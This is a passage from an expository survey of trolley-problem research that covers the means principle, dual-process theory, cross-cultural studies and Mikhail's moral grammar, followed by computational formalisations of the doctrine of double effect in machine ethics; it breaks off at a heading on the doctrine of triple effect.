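Only the means principle and ordinary judgements of intention predict both results. Neither explains why contact makes the effect so much larger. In Cushman and Young's stories with trivial stakes, contact did not affect how intentional the outcome seemed to people. The verdicts therefore seem to reflect at least two responses, a weak one to harm as a means and a stronger one to force, contact or something that goes with them.

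### Fast and slow moral judgement

Greene's explanation of Footbridge is part of a broader dual-process theory of moral judgement, which holds that people have quick, automatic reactions and can also reason slowly and deliberately. The quick reactions usually favour what Greene calls deontological verdicts, which fit rules and rights, such as a refusal to kill one person to save five. Deliberate reasoning usually favours utilitarian verdicts, which fit the aim of producing the best overall result. Pushing a man off a bridge sets off a strong reaction that few people override. Throwing a switch sets off a weak reaction or none, so most people count the lives and approve.

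These labels describe verdicts, not the reasons for them. Bago and colleagues stress that someone who accepts a sacrifice need not be a utilitarian. That person might instead accept the doctrine of double effect, which also allows the sacrifice in Switch.

Researchers test the theory by making it harder or easier for people to deliberate. They might ask participants to memorise a string of digits while reading a dilemma, give them only a few seconds to answer, or tell them to think carefully first. If the theory is right, people who are less able to deliberate should reject sacrifices more often.

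*Intuitive deontology* (2025) pooled 731 results from 139 studies of this kind. It found an effect in the direction Greene predicted, with an odds ratio of 1.18, which would turn an even split over a dilemma into about 54 to 46. The odds ratio between Switch and Footbridge in the large replication was 11.54, so changing how much people deliberate affects their judgements far less than changing the story.

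Weak effects might mean that dual-process theory is wrong, or that memorising digits does little to stop people from thinking about a short story. Either way, such experiments cannot settle whether people follow the means principle. According to dual-process theory, a quick reaction drives the verdict on Footbridge, but that reaction could be to force, to the use of a person as a means, or to both together. People could apply an unstated rule about means quickly and without effort.

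### Do people in different countries agree?

If the means principle is part of a moral capacity that all humans share, people everywhere should show some sign of it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of trolley verdicts across countries. It used 70,000 responses from visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered the classic trolley cases. Each visitor saw illustrated versions of Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order and chose what the man in the picture should do.

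On average across countries, 81 per cent of people chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues think basic features of human thought explain this order better than local customs do.

However, the order does not show that the means principle is universal. The study did not include Man-in-Front, so it compared Loop with Switch, which differ in track layout as well as in the role of the man's body. Loop is also harder to interpret because, as Awad and colleagues note, many people struggle to decide whether the agent intends the death or merely foresees it.

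The level of approval varied much more than the ranking of the cases. The share of people who accepted the push was three times as high in the study by Awad and colleagues as in the replication by Klein and colleagues, where it was 17 per cent. One study asked whether the act was permissible and the other whether someone should do it, and a person might think one without the other. The participants also differed. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of theirs were young, college-educated men.

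Approval also varied between countries, and part of the reason may be social. Awad and colleagues found that people accepted sacrifices more often in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easy to form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlations for the three cases were between 0.56 and 0.67. Earlier experiments, mostly in Western countries, had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, so endorsing them may be risky where friends are hard to replace. This pressure might change what people believe or only what they are willing to say. If it changes only what they say, the countries would differ in performance, and the underlying rules could be the same everywhere.

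The replication in 45 countries by Bago and colleagues tests force and means more directly, but it excluded 81 per cent of the 27,502 people it recruited from the main analysis. More than half of those recruited already knew dilemmas of this kind, and many failed attention checks. The researchers wanted 1,800 people in each of three groups of countries to test whether force and means work together. They ended up with 2,971 in the Western group, but only 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern.

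Personal force made people judge acts less acceptable in all three groups. The evidence that personal force interacts with using harm as a means was strong in the Western group but inconclusive in the other two. When the researchers included participants who already knew such dilemmas, the evidence was also strong in the Southern group. When they excluded nobody, it was strong in all three.

Bago and colleagues also told the story with a speedboat and drowning swimmers instead of a trolley. In that version, the combined effect of force and means was about half as large in the Western group and remained inconclusive elsewhere, even when no participants were excluded. The stories had the same structure, so a rule that depended only on force and means should have given similar results. But participants may have found the speedboat story harder to follow, particularly outside the West, where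 more of them reported being confused.

### Three readings of the evidence

Feltz and May consider three conclusions that someone might draw from the fact that contact makes the means effect so much larger.

A sceptic would conclude that the means principle plays no real part in ordinary moral judgement. On Greene's view, for example, force, action and means jointly set off an alarm about violence, and people don't check for each one separately. The small effect that remains without contact would then be a performance error. If this is right, philosophers can no longer defend the doctrine of double effect by saying that it explains what most people already believe.

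The gap between Loop and Man-in-Front is a problem for the sceptic because careless reading could not easily produce it. People who confuse the two stories will tend to judge them the same way, which would shrink the gap. The effect also appears without violence. In one of Feltz and May's examples, bleach is spreading towards five rare books. Many people think it acceptable to divert the bleach, even though it will destroy one other book. People are less willing to accept using someone else's book to divert it.

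A defender of the means principle could reply that people care about means, and that contact only helps them notice when someone is being used as a means. Feltz and May compare this to seeing colours. You have to open your eyes to see that an apple is red, but having them open is not part of your reason for thinking it is red. Similarly, contact might draw attention to the agent's plan without counting as a reason against the act.

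This reply is doubtful because the use of the man is fairly obvious in Loop. The story would make no sense without explaining that his body will stop the trolley. Feltz and May add that defenders of the doctrine do not usually describe the distinction as hard to notice. But the reply can be tested. If people overlook the agent's plan in Loop, pointing it out before they answer should lower approval towards the level for Footbridge.

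The third, moderately sceptical conclusion is that whether harm is a means or a side effect matters only in combination with something else, for some people, or in some situations. Feltz and May describe four versions of this conclusion.

One version is that people respond to typical acts of violence, in which someone actively and personally harms a victim as a means. This has the same difficulty with Loop and the books as the sceptic's view. Another is that people respond to how deeply the agent is involved in the harm. Someone who needs a death for his plan is more involved than someone who merely foresees it, and someone who pushes the victim is more involved still. This fits both the small gap and the large one. But without a separate way to measure involvement, a theorist could fit this account to almost any set of verdicts by deciding afterwards which agent was more involved.

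People may also differ in how strongly they separate means from side effects. Feltz and May point out that if the standardised difference were 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, the average would be about 0.5. Averages alone could not distinguish this from a weak preference that everyone shares. Researchers would need to give each person many pairs of cases like Loop and Man-in-Front and see whether the same people separate means from side effects every time. If they do, there may be no single rule for a model of "people's judgements" to capture.

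Finally, the means principle may apply to some kinds of harm more than others. We generally think that nobody is entitled to risk killing other people, either as a means or as a side effect, so the distinction may matter less for deaths than for property damage or pollution. Feltz's experiments on euthanasia are consistent with this. Participants judged a doctor's act about equally whether the patient's death was a means or a foreseen side effect, and their judgements depended most on whether the patient had asked to die. If this is correct, researchers have spent decades testing the means principle mainly in cases where it has least influence. Feltz and May could not test the idea properly because too few of the 101 studies concerned anything other than death or injury.

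## How does a moral grammar turn a story into a verdict?

Applying the means principle requires deciding which harms in a story are means. In the experiments described so far, researchers made that decision when they wrote the stories. John Mikhail has tried to make it by rule. His model takes a description of an action, classifies its effects as means or side effects, and returns one of three verdicts: forbidden, permissible or obligatory. *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (Mikhail, 2011) sets the model out formally. The term "moral grammar" reflects Rawls's comparison of morality with language.

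The model has two kinds of rules. Conversion rules turn the story into a structured description of the act. Deontic rules, which are about what people may or must do, then turn that description into a verdict.

### From a story to an act tree

Munneke and Szymanik (2015), in *A Non-monotonic Extension of Universal Moral Grammar Theory*, divide the process into five stages:

1. Put the events in order of time.
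2. Work out what caused what.
3. Label each effect good, bad or neutral. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. Decide which effects the agent intended and which the agent only foresaw.
5. Apply the deontic rules.

The fourth stage is difficult because trolley stories often leave out what the agent wants. Mikhail handles this by presuming that the agent has good intentions. According to *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013), the model starts by treating good effects as goals and bad effects as side effects. A bad effect counts as a means only if it helps to bring about the goal.

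In Switch, the bystander throws the switch and the trolley turns onto the side track. The turn has two separate results: the trolley misses the five, and it hits the one man, who dies. The bystander's presumed goal is to save the five. We find the means by working back from that goal: the trolley turned, and it turned because the bystander threw the switch. The collision is not one of the means, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

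In Footbridge, the bystander pushes the stranger onto the track, where the trolley hits him. The collision both stops the trolley and kills him. The good and bad effects are the same as in Switch, but here working back from the goal leads to the collision, because nothing else stops the trolley.

An act tree is a diagram that orders what an agent did into means, ends and side effects. These are the trees for the two cases:

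```
SWITCH

throws the switch                         ACT
└─ trolley turns onto the side track      MEANS
   ├─ trolley misses the five             GOAL
   └─ trolley hits the man                SIDE EFFECT (battery)
      └─ the man dies                     SIDE EFFECT (homicide)

FOOTBRIDGE

pushes the man                            ACT
└─ man falls in front of the trolley      MEANS
   └─ trolley hits the man                MEANS (battery)
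      ├─ trolley stops before the five    GOAL
      └─ the man dies                     SIDE EFFECT (homicide)
```

Battery is, roughly, harmful contact with someone's body. It lies on a side branch in Switch and on the path from the act to the goal in Footbridge. The death is a side effect in both trees, even in Footbridge, because a collision that stopped the trolley would save the five whether or not the stranger survived. The model can therefore classify the push as wrong without assuming that the bystander intended a death, which is how Mikhail avoids Foot's difficulty about the man stuck in the cave.

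### Applying the deontic rules

The model needs four deontic rules for these cases. The first two ban battery and homicide. The third, the rescue principle, requires people to prevent a death if they can do so without serious risk to themselves and without breaking a more basic rule. The fourth, the doctrine of double effect, can excuse an act that would otherwise break a ban. The version in *Universal moral grammar* also requires that there be no morally better alternative.

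All three verdicts depend on the idea of a forbidden act. An act is permissible if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if failing to do it is forbidden. Munneke and Szymanik give the general form of a deontic rule as

D(A) ↔ A(F₁, …, Fₙ)

which means that an act A has the status D if and only if it has the features F₁ to Fₙ. In Footbridge, A is the bystander's pushing the stranger at a particular time and in particular circumstances. Its features include battery as a means, and D is "forbidden".

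The bystander in Switch knows that turning the trolley will make it hit and kill the man, so the turn falls under both bans. But the doctrine of double effect excuses it, because throwing a switch is not wrong in itself, the harm is a side effect rather than a means of saving the five, five lives outweigh one, and there is no less harmful way to save them. The turn is therefore not forbidden. It is not obligatory either, because the rescue principle does not require anyone to save lives by killing, so the model returns "permissible".

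Pushing the man in Footbridge falls under the same bans and has the same balance of lives, but the doctrine does not excuse it, because the bystander must intend the collision to stop the trolley. The model therefore returns "forbidden". Leaving the five to die does not break the rescue principle, since the only way to save them breaks a ban.

### What counts as battery?

Mikhail takes his definition of battery from tort law, which covers wrongs that people can sue over. *Any Animal Whatever?* (2014) presents the elements of harmful battery as possible building blocks of moral judgement. The draft of that article, *Any Animal Whatever* (Mikhail, 2013), gives a longer account and identifies three elements: an act, an intention and a contact.

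The act is only a voluntary movement of the body. When someone fires a gun, the act is the movement of the hand and finger, while the bullet's flight and the wound are consequences.

Intention is more complicated, because American tort law counts people as intending whatever they are nearly certain will happen. Mikhail gives the example of a golfer who is sure he cannot hit the ball across a pond but tries his hardest anyway. Under the legal definition, he intends to lose the ball. Mikhail therefore separates battery by purpose, in which the agent aims at the contact, from battery by knowledge, in which the agent only expects it. Footbridge is battery by purpose, but Switch is battery by knowledge, because we would not ordinarily say that the bystander turned the trolley in order to hit the man.

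A person can commit battery without touching the victim. A child who pulls away a chair as an elderly woman sits down can commit battery, because the woman's contact with the floor counts. Dropping a man in front of a trolley or steering a trolley into him also counts as battery.

Under this broad definition, Footbridge and Trapdoor, in which a switch drops the man from the bridge, have nearly the same act tree and get the same verdict. But Feltz and May's meta-analysis showed that people object much more strongly to harm as a means when it involves physical contact. Mikhail's model gets the direction of the means effect right, but it cannot represent this difference in strength because it returns only "forbidden" or "permissible".

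Lawyers have not fully settled the definition of battery either. In an article reviewed on Jotwell, Moore reports that courts disagree about what a person must intend for an act to count as battery.

### Defences and exceptions

Boxers hit each other on purpose without committing battery because they have consented. Consent can be express, implied or hypothetical, and it has limits. A hockey player accepts rough contact within the rules but may still have a claim against an opponent who starts a fight. A nurse's examination and a sexual assault might involve the same physical movements, so the difference can depend on what the nurse was thinking and what the patient had agreed to. Self-defence and defence of others are also recognised defences.

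Mikhail suggests that humans and some other animals may share the basic ban on harmful contact, while at least some of the defences are uniquely human. Recognising consent, for example, often requires working out what someone else thinks. He offers this as a hypothesis and does not examine the research on animals in detail.

The defences also make the logic harder. Munneke and Szymanik point out that people assume there is no excuse until they learn of one. We condemn a burglar who robs a pharmacy, but may change our minds if we learn that he stole medicine because it was the only way to save his wife. Ordinary logic does not allow this kind of reversal, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when we add more. Munneke and Szymanik therefore propose default logic, in which a bad act is forbidden unless there is evidence of an excuse.

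Munneke and Szymanik tested a related idea on 241 Americans, who read about a man whose profitable project damaged the environment as a side effect. Participants rated how far he intended the damage, from 0 to 100. The average was 80 when the project severely hurt the environment and 73 when it destroyed a single tree. Munneke and Szymanik think that people attribute intention in order to deny the man an excuse. Any theory on which disapproval makes harm seem more intentional would predict the same result, so the experiment is only a weak test of default logic. The results are harder to reconcile with the presumption of good intentions, since even the loss of one tree got a high rating.

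### Twelve trolley problems

Mikhail wrote twelve trolley problems to test whether the rules worked beyond Switch and Footbridge. They include Loop, Man-in-Front and Trapdoor, which he calls Drop Man. Several others change a feature that one of the deontic rules depends on:

- In Collapse Bridge, a switch brings down a footbridge to block the trolley, and a man on the bridge dies as a side effect. The verdict is "permissible".
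- In Implied Consent, someone throws a man out of the trolley's path, which hurts him but saves his life. This is permissible because he would presumably agree to it.
- In Intentional Homicide, the person at the switch turns the trolley because he wants the man on the side track dead. This is forbidden.
- In Better Alternative, there is a less harmful way to save the five, so turning the trolley onto one person is forbidden.
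- In Disproportional Death, turning the trolley would do more harm than it prevented, so it is forbidden.
- In Costless Rescue, turning the trolley would save people and hurt nobody. This is obligatory.

Mikhail's four short rules yield the verdict he treats as the considered judgement in each of the twelve problems. These verdicts are varied and include an obligation. But Mikhail already knew what people thought of many of these cases when he wrote the rules, so new cases would be a stronger test.

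The model agrees with the large majority of people's answers to Switch and Footbridge. In Loop, where it returns "forbidden", people are almost evenly divided. That verdict matches the majority of Mikhail's participants but not the majority in the replication by Klein and colleagues.

Mikhail could say that the people who judged the action in Loop permissible made performance errors. Demont warns that this kind of explanation can be circular, because the psychologists who decide which judgements reflect moral competence are also building the theory of it.

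Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, objects that the model cannot explain some broad patterns in people's judgements, including differences between men and women and a preference for saving relatives, the young and members of one's own group. None of the four rules mentions who the victims are. Martin concludes that either the moral grammar contains the wrong rules or people do not have a moral grammar. But the preference for relatives may reflect bias or self-interest, which considered judgements exclude, in which case the grammar need not explain it. A preference for saving a child who is a stranger is harder to dismiss in this way.

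Even a perfect match would not show whether people mentally build anything like an act tree. Mikhail borrows the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the brain tissue that carries out those steps. Moral grammar is mainly a theory of the problem. Testing a theory of the steps would require other evidence, such as whether people take longer to judge stories with more complicated trees.

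### Greene's dilemmas as crimes

Mikhail also used legal categories to criticise a well-known 2001 experiment. Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered 25 "personal" dilemmas and 19 "impersonal" ones. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with emotion, including the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. Greene took this as evidence that emotion drives deontological judgements.

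Mikhail (2011), in *Emotion, Neuroscience, and Law*, went through the dilemmas as a lawyer would and classified the acts they described.

| Type of case | Personal | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful battery or intentional homicide | 22 | 1 |
| Rape or sexual battery | 2 | 0 |
| Negligent failure to rescue | 1 | 0 |
| Battery that is foreseen but not purposeful | 0 | 4 |
| Trade-offs between risks in vaccination and environmental policy | 0 | 5 |
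| Other cases, such as fraud, theft and tax evasion | 0 | 9 |

On this analysis, the labels "personal" and "impersonal" are misleading, because the personal stories were almost all about violent wrongs and the impersonal ones were what Mikhail calls "a disorderly grab bag". People unsurprisingly react more emotionally to murder than to insider trading, so the difference in brain activity does not show that there are two ways of making moral judgements, one deontological and the other utilitarian.

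Mikhail argues that people unconsciously classify an act as battery or murder and then respond emotionally to that classification. The scans cannot establish that the classification comes first, because a quick aversion to violence would also produce more emotional activity for the personal cases, without any analysis of purpose and contact. The later experiments by Greene and by Bago and colleagues are more informative about what people respond to, because they vary force and means separately within similar stories.

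### Could children learn these rules?

Mikhail argues that people have a moral grammar and that part of it is innate. He models his argument on Chomsky's claim that children know more grammar than they could have learned from the speech they hear.

In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail replies to Chandra Sripada, a critic of moral nativism, the view that some moral knowledge is innate. Mikhail says that Sripada underestimates what children have to learn. Parents could simply tell their children commands such as "share your toys" and "don't hit other children", but Mikhail thinks that even young children's moral knowledge resembles a legal code, with abstract ideas about crimes and agreements.

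Some of Mikhail's evidence comes from developmental psychology. According to *Universal moral grammar*, children of three or four use an agent's purpose to distinguish acts with the same result, and they treat hitting someone as a different kind of wrong from wearing pyjamas to school. Children of four or five think an accomplice deserves less punishment than the main offender. Mikhail says the evidence as a whole gives the theory "at least modest support".

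In rough outline, the argument is that children come to judge by complex rules, such as those that distinguish battery by purpose from battery by knowledge. Adults cannot state these rules and so cannot teach them directly. The commands and scoldings children receive fit many possible rules, yet children end up with much the same ones. Something in the child's mind must therefore favour those rules from the start.

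However, adults can teach a rule without stating it. A parent who scolds a child for throwing a cup but comforts one who drops it provides evidence that purpose matters. To show that children get too little evidence of this kind, researchers would have to record what children see and hear, as linguists do with speech. Statistical accounts of rule learning also suggest that a few examples may teach a learner more than nativists assume.

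It is also unclear whether people end up with the same rules. Nearly everyone learns to treat deliberate harm as worse than an accident, but adults split almost evenly on Loop. The innateness argument is strongest for distinctions that everyone makes. Many of these distinctions, such as the one between purpose and accident, also matter outside morality, so an innate ability to understand other people's actions might be enough to explain them.

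### Is morality like language?

In 2007, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob challenged the comparison between moral judgement and language. They questioned whether moral judgement is a separate mental faculty, whether it has a hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and whether moral differences between cultures resemble grammatical differences between languages. They concluded that ideas from grammar are of little use for understanding moral judgement.

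The hierarchy in act trees belongs to actions in general, so it doesn't answer the question about structure. We could draw a similar tree for making tea, with boiling the water as a means and a steamed-up window as a side effect. Only the labels "good" and "bad" and the deontic rules are specifically moral, and these are fairly simple.

The analogy with language is also weak on cultural differences. On one influential view in linguistics, a child learning a language settles a few fixed options, such as whether the verb comes before the object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Trolley verdicts instead vary by degree. In the 42-country study by Awad and colleagues, approval was higher in some countries than in others, but the order of the three cases by approval stayed the same.

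Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) raised the related question of whether people with different moral grammars would find each other incomprehensible, as speakers of Chinese and Italian do. In everyday life, people with different moral views can mostly understand each other. A person who eats meat can usually follow a vegetarian's objection to it, and may come to agree.

Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser replied to Dupoux and Jacob that the analogy is a guide to research, a point Mallon's commentary also makes. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it means giving up the analogy as evidence for an innate moral faculty, because an analogy can suggest useful questions without suggesting the right answers.

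Prinz argues in *Is Morality Innate?* that people acquire moral rules through emotions and other abilities that did not evolve for morality. He rejects the long philosophical tradition that humans are moral by nature. A child whose parents react angrily when he hits his sister might come to feel bad about hitting, and this feeling would be the basis of his rule against hitting.

Hauser and his co-authors replied that even their critics accept that people represent actions, intentions, causes and consequences when they make moral judgements. They argued that people must therefore have some moral principles that refer to these things. Prinz could accept this and still deny that the principles are innate, because a rule against harming people on purpose refers to intentions whether a child is born with it or learns it from an angry parent.

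Demont asks where the concept of battery comes from if the moral grammar is internal to the mind. The model takes its definition from official legal texts, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a child implicitly understands contact without "express, implied or hypothetical consent". A defender could answer that the child needs only a rough version of the concept, which lawyers later refined. Researchers would then have to find out what that rough version contains instead of copying the definition from the law.

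### What the reader of the story supplies

Mikhail has criticised Greene for not explaining how people extract the morally relevant features from a story. His own conversion rules explain part of this, but they depend on much knowledge that the stories leave out. A reader of Footbridge must know that a trolley can kill a man and accept that his body could stop it. The reader must also assume that a man standing with his back turned has not agreed to die.

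A reader also has to choose how to describe the act. "Moving a lever", "turning a trolley" and "killing a man" can all describe what the bystander does in Switch. The first is harmless and the last is a serious wrong, so the verdict depends on putting the right descriptions in the right places on the tree.

In Loop, the choice of goal can reverse the verdict even when two readers apply the same deontic rules. One reader might think the bystander's goal is to get the trolley off the main track. The collision happens after that, so the collision goes on a side branch and the model allows the turn. Another might think the goal is to keep the five alive. The trolley would come back round and kill them if it did not hit the man, so the collision is on the path to the goal and the model forbids the turn.

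A researcher who already knows how people judged Loop could therefore choose the tree that gives the right answer. To prevent this, one group could draw the trees without knowing the verdicts, and another could judge the stories. If the first group often disagreed about where the collision belonged in Loop, that might explain why the second group was so divided.

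## How can the doctrine of double effect be written for a computer?

In Mikhail's model, a person still has to decide whether a harm lies on the path to the goal. A computer can apply the doctrine of double effect only if the programmer replaces that decision with a calculation, which requires exact definitions of "means" and "intends". Computer scientists have published several sets of definitions, which lead to the same verdicts on Switch and Footbridge but different verdicts on other cases.

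*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives one of the fullest versions of the doctrine for a computer. It uses a logic with symbols for events, facts that change over time, and what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from a list of statements, then checks an act against each of the doctrine's conditions.

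### The conditions in words and symbols

Suppose agent a is considering act α at time t in situation σ. Γ is the list of statements that describe the situation and how the world works. "Γ ⊢" means that a statement follows from the list, and "Γ ⊬" means that it does not. The function μ gives each effect a utility, a number that is positive for good effects and negative for bad ones.

| Condition | In symbols |
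|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| Net utility exceeds a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ Σ (Σ μ of effects started − Σ μ of effects ended) > γ, where the outer sum runs over every moment from t + 1 to a horizon H |
| The agent intends a good effect | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for at least one good effect g |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad effect b |
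| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every bad b and good g |

O stands for "ought", I for "intends" and ▷ for "is a means to". The full version also counts ending something bad as a good effect, and ending something good as a bad one. The published formula for the first condition has an extra "not" before the O, apparently by mistake.

Two of these conditions require only that something does not follow from Γ. If the programmer forgets to state that an act is forbidden, or that the agent wants someone dead, the act passes.

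Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a further condition that they did not program. If the act has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that he did not have to act. Someone who was delighted that a runaway trolley gave him an excuse to kill would fail this condition. To check it, a program would have to work out what the agent would prefer in situations that do not exist, which is hard to compute. The follow-up paper *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) repeats that the full doctrine needs statements about such situations.

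### Testing for a means by deletion

To decide whether a harm is a means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine the world without the people and things involved in it:

1. List every person and thing named in the harmful effect.
2. Delete every statement in Γ that mentions any of them.
3. Check whether the good effect still follows from the remaining statements.
4. If it does, the harm is a side effect. If it does not, the harm is a means.

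In symbols, ⊙(b) is the set of names in the harmful effect b, and ⊗(Γ, ⊙(b)) is what remains of Γ after the deletion. The harm is a means if

⊗(Γ, ⊙(b)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

The published formula subtracts the remaining statements from Γ, which would leave exactly the statements that should be removed, but the explanation in words makes the intended test clear.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on versions of Switch and Footbridge with two people on the main track instead of five. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else 0, and the threshold is 0.5. They did not run Loop, but we can work out what their definitions imply for it.

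| Condition | Switch | Footbridge | Loop (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not forbidden | passes | passes | passes |
| Net utility above 0.5 | passes: two deaths become one | passes: two deaths become one | passes: two deaths become one |
| Intends a good effect and no bad one | passes | passes | passes |
| Pair still live if we delete the third person | yes | no | no |
| Verdict | allows | forbids | forbids |

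In Switch, the trolley leaves the main track whether or not anyone is standing on the side track, so the pair still survive when the third person is deleted. In Footbridge, deleting the third person leaves nobody to push, and the trolley kills the pair. In Loop, deleting the third person leaves the side track empty, so the trolley follows it back to the pair. Man-in-Front is permissible under the same test because the heavy object still stops the trolley.

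This test is close to the absent-victim rule, under which the plan must work without the victim. It can go wrong when the victim has another role in the story. Suppose the man on the side track in Switch had earlier given the bystander the key to the switch. Deleting every statement about him would delete the key too, so the pair would die and his death would wrongly count as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and give their own example, in which someone hits a window with a bat. The harmful event involves the window, so the test deletes the window whose breaking it is supposed to explain.

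### How does a prevented death count?

The utility formula counts only effects that the act starts or ends. Turning the trolley starts one, the death of the person on the side track. The two people on the main track are alive before and after the turn, so it neither starts nor ends anything for them. Even if their being alive counted, it would add nothing to the total, because being alive has a utility of 0. Taken literally, the formula gives the turn a negative total, so the turn is forbidden.

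The program allows the turn, so it must count utility in some other way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each case with and without the act to work out the utility, presumably by comparing the two simulations. Two people die without the turn and one dies with it, so the turn gains 1, which is above the threshold.

The comparison has another problem if it adds up utility at every moment, as the formula does. A person who has been dead for ten moments then counts as −10. Suppose that turning the trolley would save one person but kill a different person two moments after the first would have died. The turn would gain 2 and pass easily, although one person dies either way. Counting each death once would avoid this.

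### Other tests for a means

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, test whether a harm is a means to a goal by removing the harm and leaving the victim in place. The harm E is a means to the goal G if the sentence "If E had not happened, G would not have happened" is true. Their program finds an explanation for what happened, overrides the harm, and recalculates the outcome.

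They illustrate this with two bombings that kill the same number of civilians. A terror bomber attacks civilians so that their deaths will frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber attacks a military target to end the war, knowing that civilians nearby will die. When the program overrides the civilian deaths, the terror bombing no longer ends the war but the tactical bombing still does, which shows that only the terror bomber uses the deaths as a means.

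Counterfactual tests can fail when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw another if she doesn't. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw. Because of cases like this, *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) traces the chain of events that actually occurred. An event causes the facts it brings about, and those facts cause any later event that requires them.

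A program needs a separate rule for saving people because a prevented death is not part of the chain of events that actually happen. In Berreby and colleagues' program, one event prevents a second if it removes something the second needs, everything else the second needs is in place, and the second does not happen. In Switch, turning the trolley prevents it from hitting the five people. In Footbridge, the trolley's collision with the man prevents it from hitting them, and the program forbids pushing him because one bad event prevents another.

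Avoiding counterfactuals causes a problem in Man-in-Front. Every collision in this program stops the train, so the collision with the man would count as preventing the five deaths, just as Suzy's throw counts as breaking the bottle. The heavy object behind him would make no difference, and the program would forbid the turn. It would give Loop and Man-in-Front the same verdict unless the programmer specified that the man was too light to stop the train. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018), a later paper by the same researchers, lists counterfactuals among its subjects.

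HERA is a software library for robots that builds on Martin Mose Bentzen's earlier formal version of the doctrine. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) represent a story as a network of true-or-false variables. Under their "but-for" test, a harm is a means to a good effect if both occur and removing the harm would also remove the good effect. They also give a prevented death a positive utility, so turning the trolley in Switch scores −1 for the man's death and +5 for the five who live, a total of 4.

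The but-for test produces a surprising result when a boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest passenger overboard, he will drown and the other three will live. HERA allows this because he would have drowned anyway when the boat sank. Throwing him overboard is therefore not a but-for cause of his death, so his death does not count as a consequence of the act.

HERA also treats doing nothing as having no direct consequences, so the doctrine does not apply to a bystander who lets the five die. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which encodes Kant's principle of universal law, by contrast uses a working definition of cause that allows omissions to be causes. If HERA did the same, standing by in Switch would score −5 for the five deaths and +1 for the man's survival. The doctrine would then forbid standing by, so turning the trolley would be required, not just permitted.

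Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes Juno, a re-implementation of HERA that uses the same but-for test.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the doctrine to plans with several steps. Suppose a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing the light from either step makes no difference, because the other still illuminates the room. Only removing it from both shows that the light was a means to seeing the object. The program may therefore have to try every combination of steps, and the number of combinations doubles with each added step. The paper proves that checking a plan against the doctrine is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every long plan.

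Their definition removes effects only from the agent's own actions. This works in their version of Footbridge, where the man's death is an effect of the push. But in their version of Switch, the trolley kills the man in a separate event that is not part of the agent's plan. If we write Loop the same way, there is no death to remove from the plan, so the test allows the turn. A definition that also removed effects from the trolley's movement would forbid the turn.

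### What does the agent intend?

The programs also differ in how they determine what the agent intends. HERA's programmer supplies a list of intentions. In the planning program, the agent intends the goal the programmer sets. Berreby and colleagues count an event as intended exactly when the agent uses it as a means, so one set of rules covers both conditions. As a result, their program cannot represent someone who turns the trolley in Switch because he wants the man on the side track dead. It would allow the turn, which Mikhail's model forbids.

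In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) derive an agent's intentions from his choices. Roughly, an agent who acts intends an outcome if he would not have acted that way if the act did not affect that outcome. They assume that he always chooses the act with the best expected result, given his own beliefs and values.

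In Switch, the bystander would not pull the lever if it had no effect on the five, so he intends to save them. He would still pull it if it had no effect on whether the man died, so he does not intend the death. In Loop, if pulling the lever made no difference to whether the trolley hit the man, the trolley would come back round to the five and the bystander would have no reason to pull the lever. On the rough definition, he therefore intends the collision.

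Govindarajulu and Bringsjord doubt that intentions can be inferred from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but they think most rational agents know it is out of reach and so do not intend to win it. This objection has limited force against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition of intention applies only to acts that people perform. Under that definition, someone who never buys a lottery ticket does not count as intending to win. But someone who buys a ticket only for the chance of winning would count, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would probably reject.

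Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blame between 0 and 1, but they do not say which acts are permissible. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would not help five of them, but it would cut the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling the lever is no more burdensome than doing nothing, an agent who does nothing has a degree of blame of 0.8 for the sixth person's death and 0 for the other five.

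### The doctrine of triple effect

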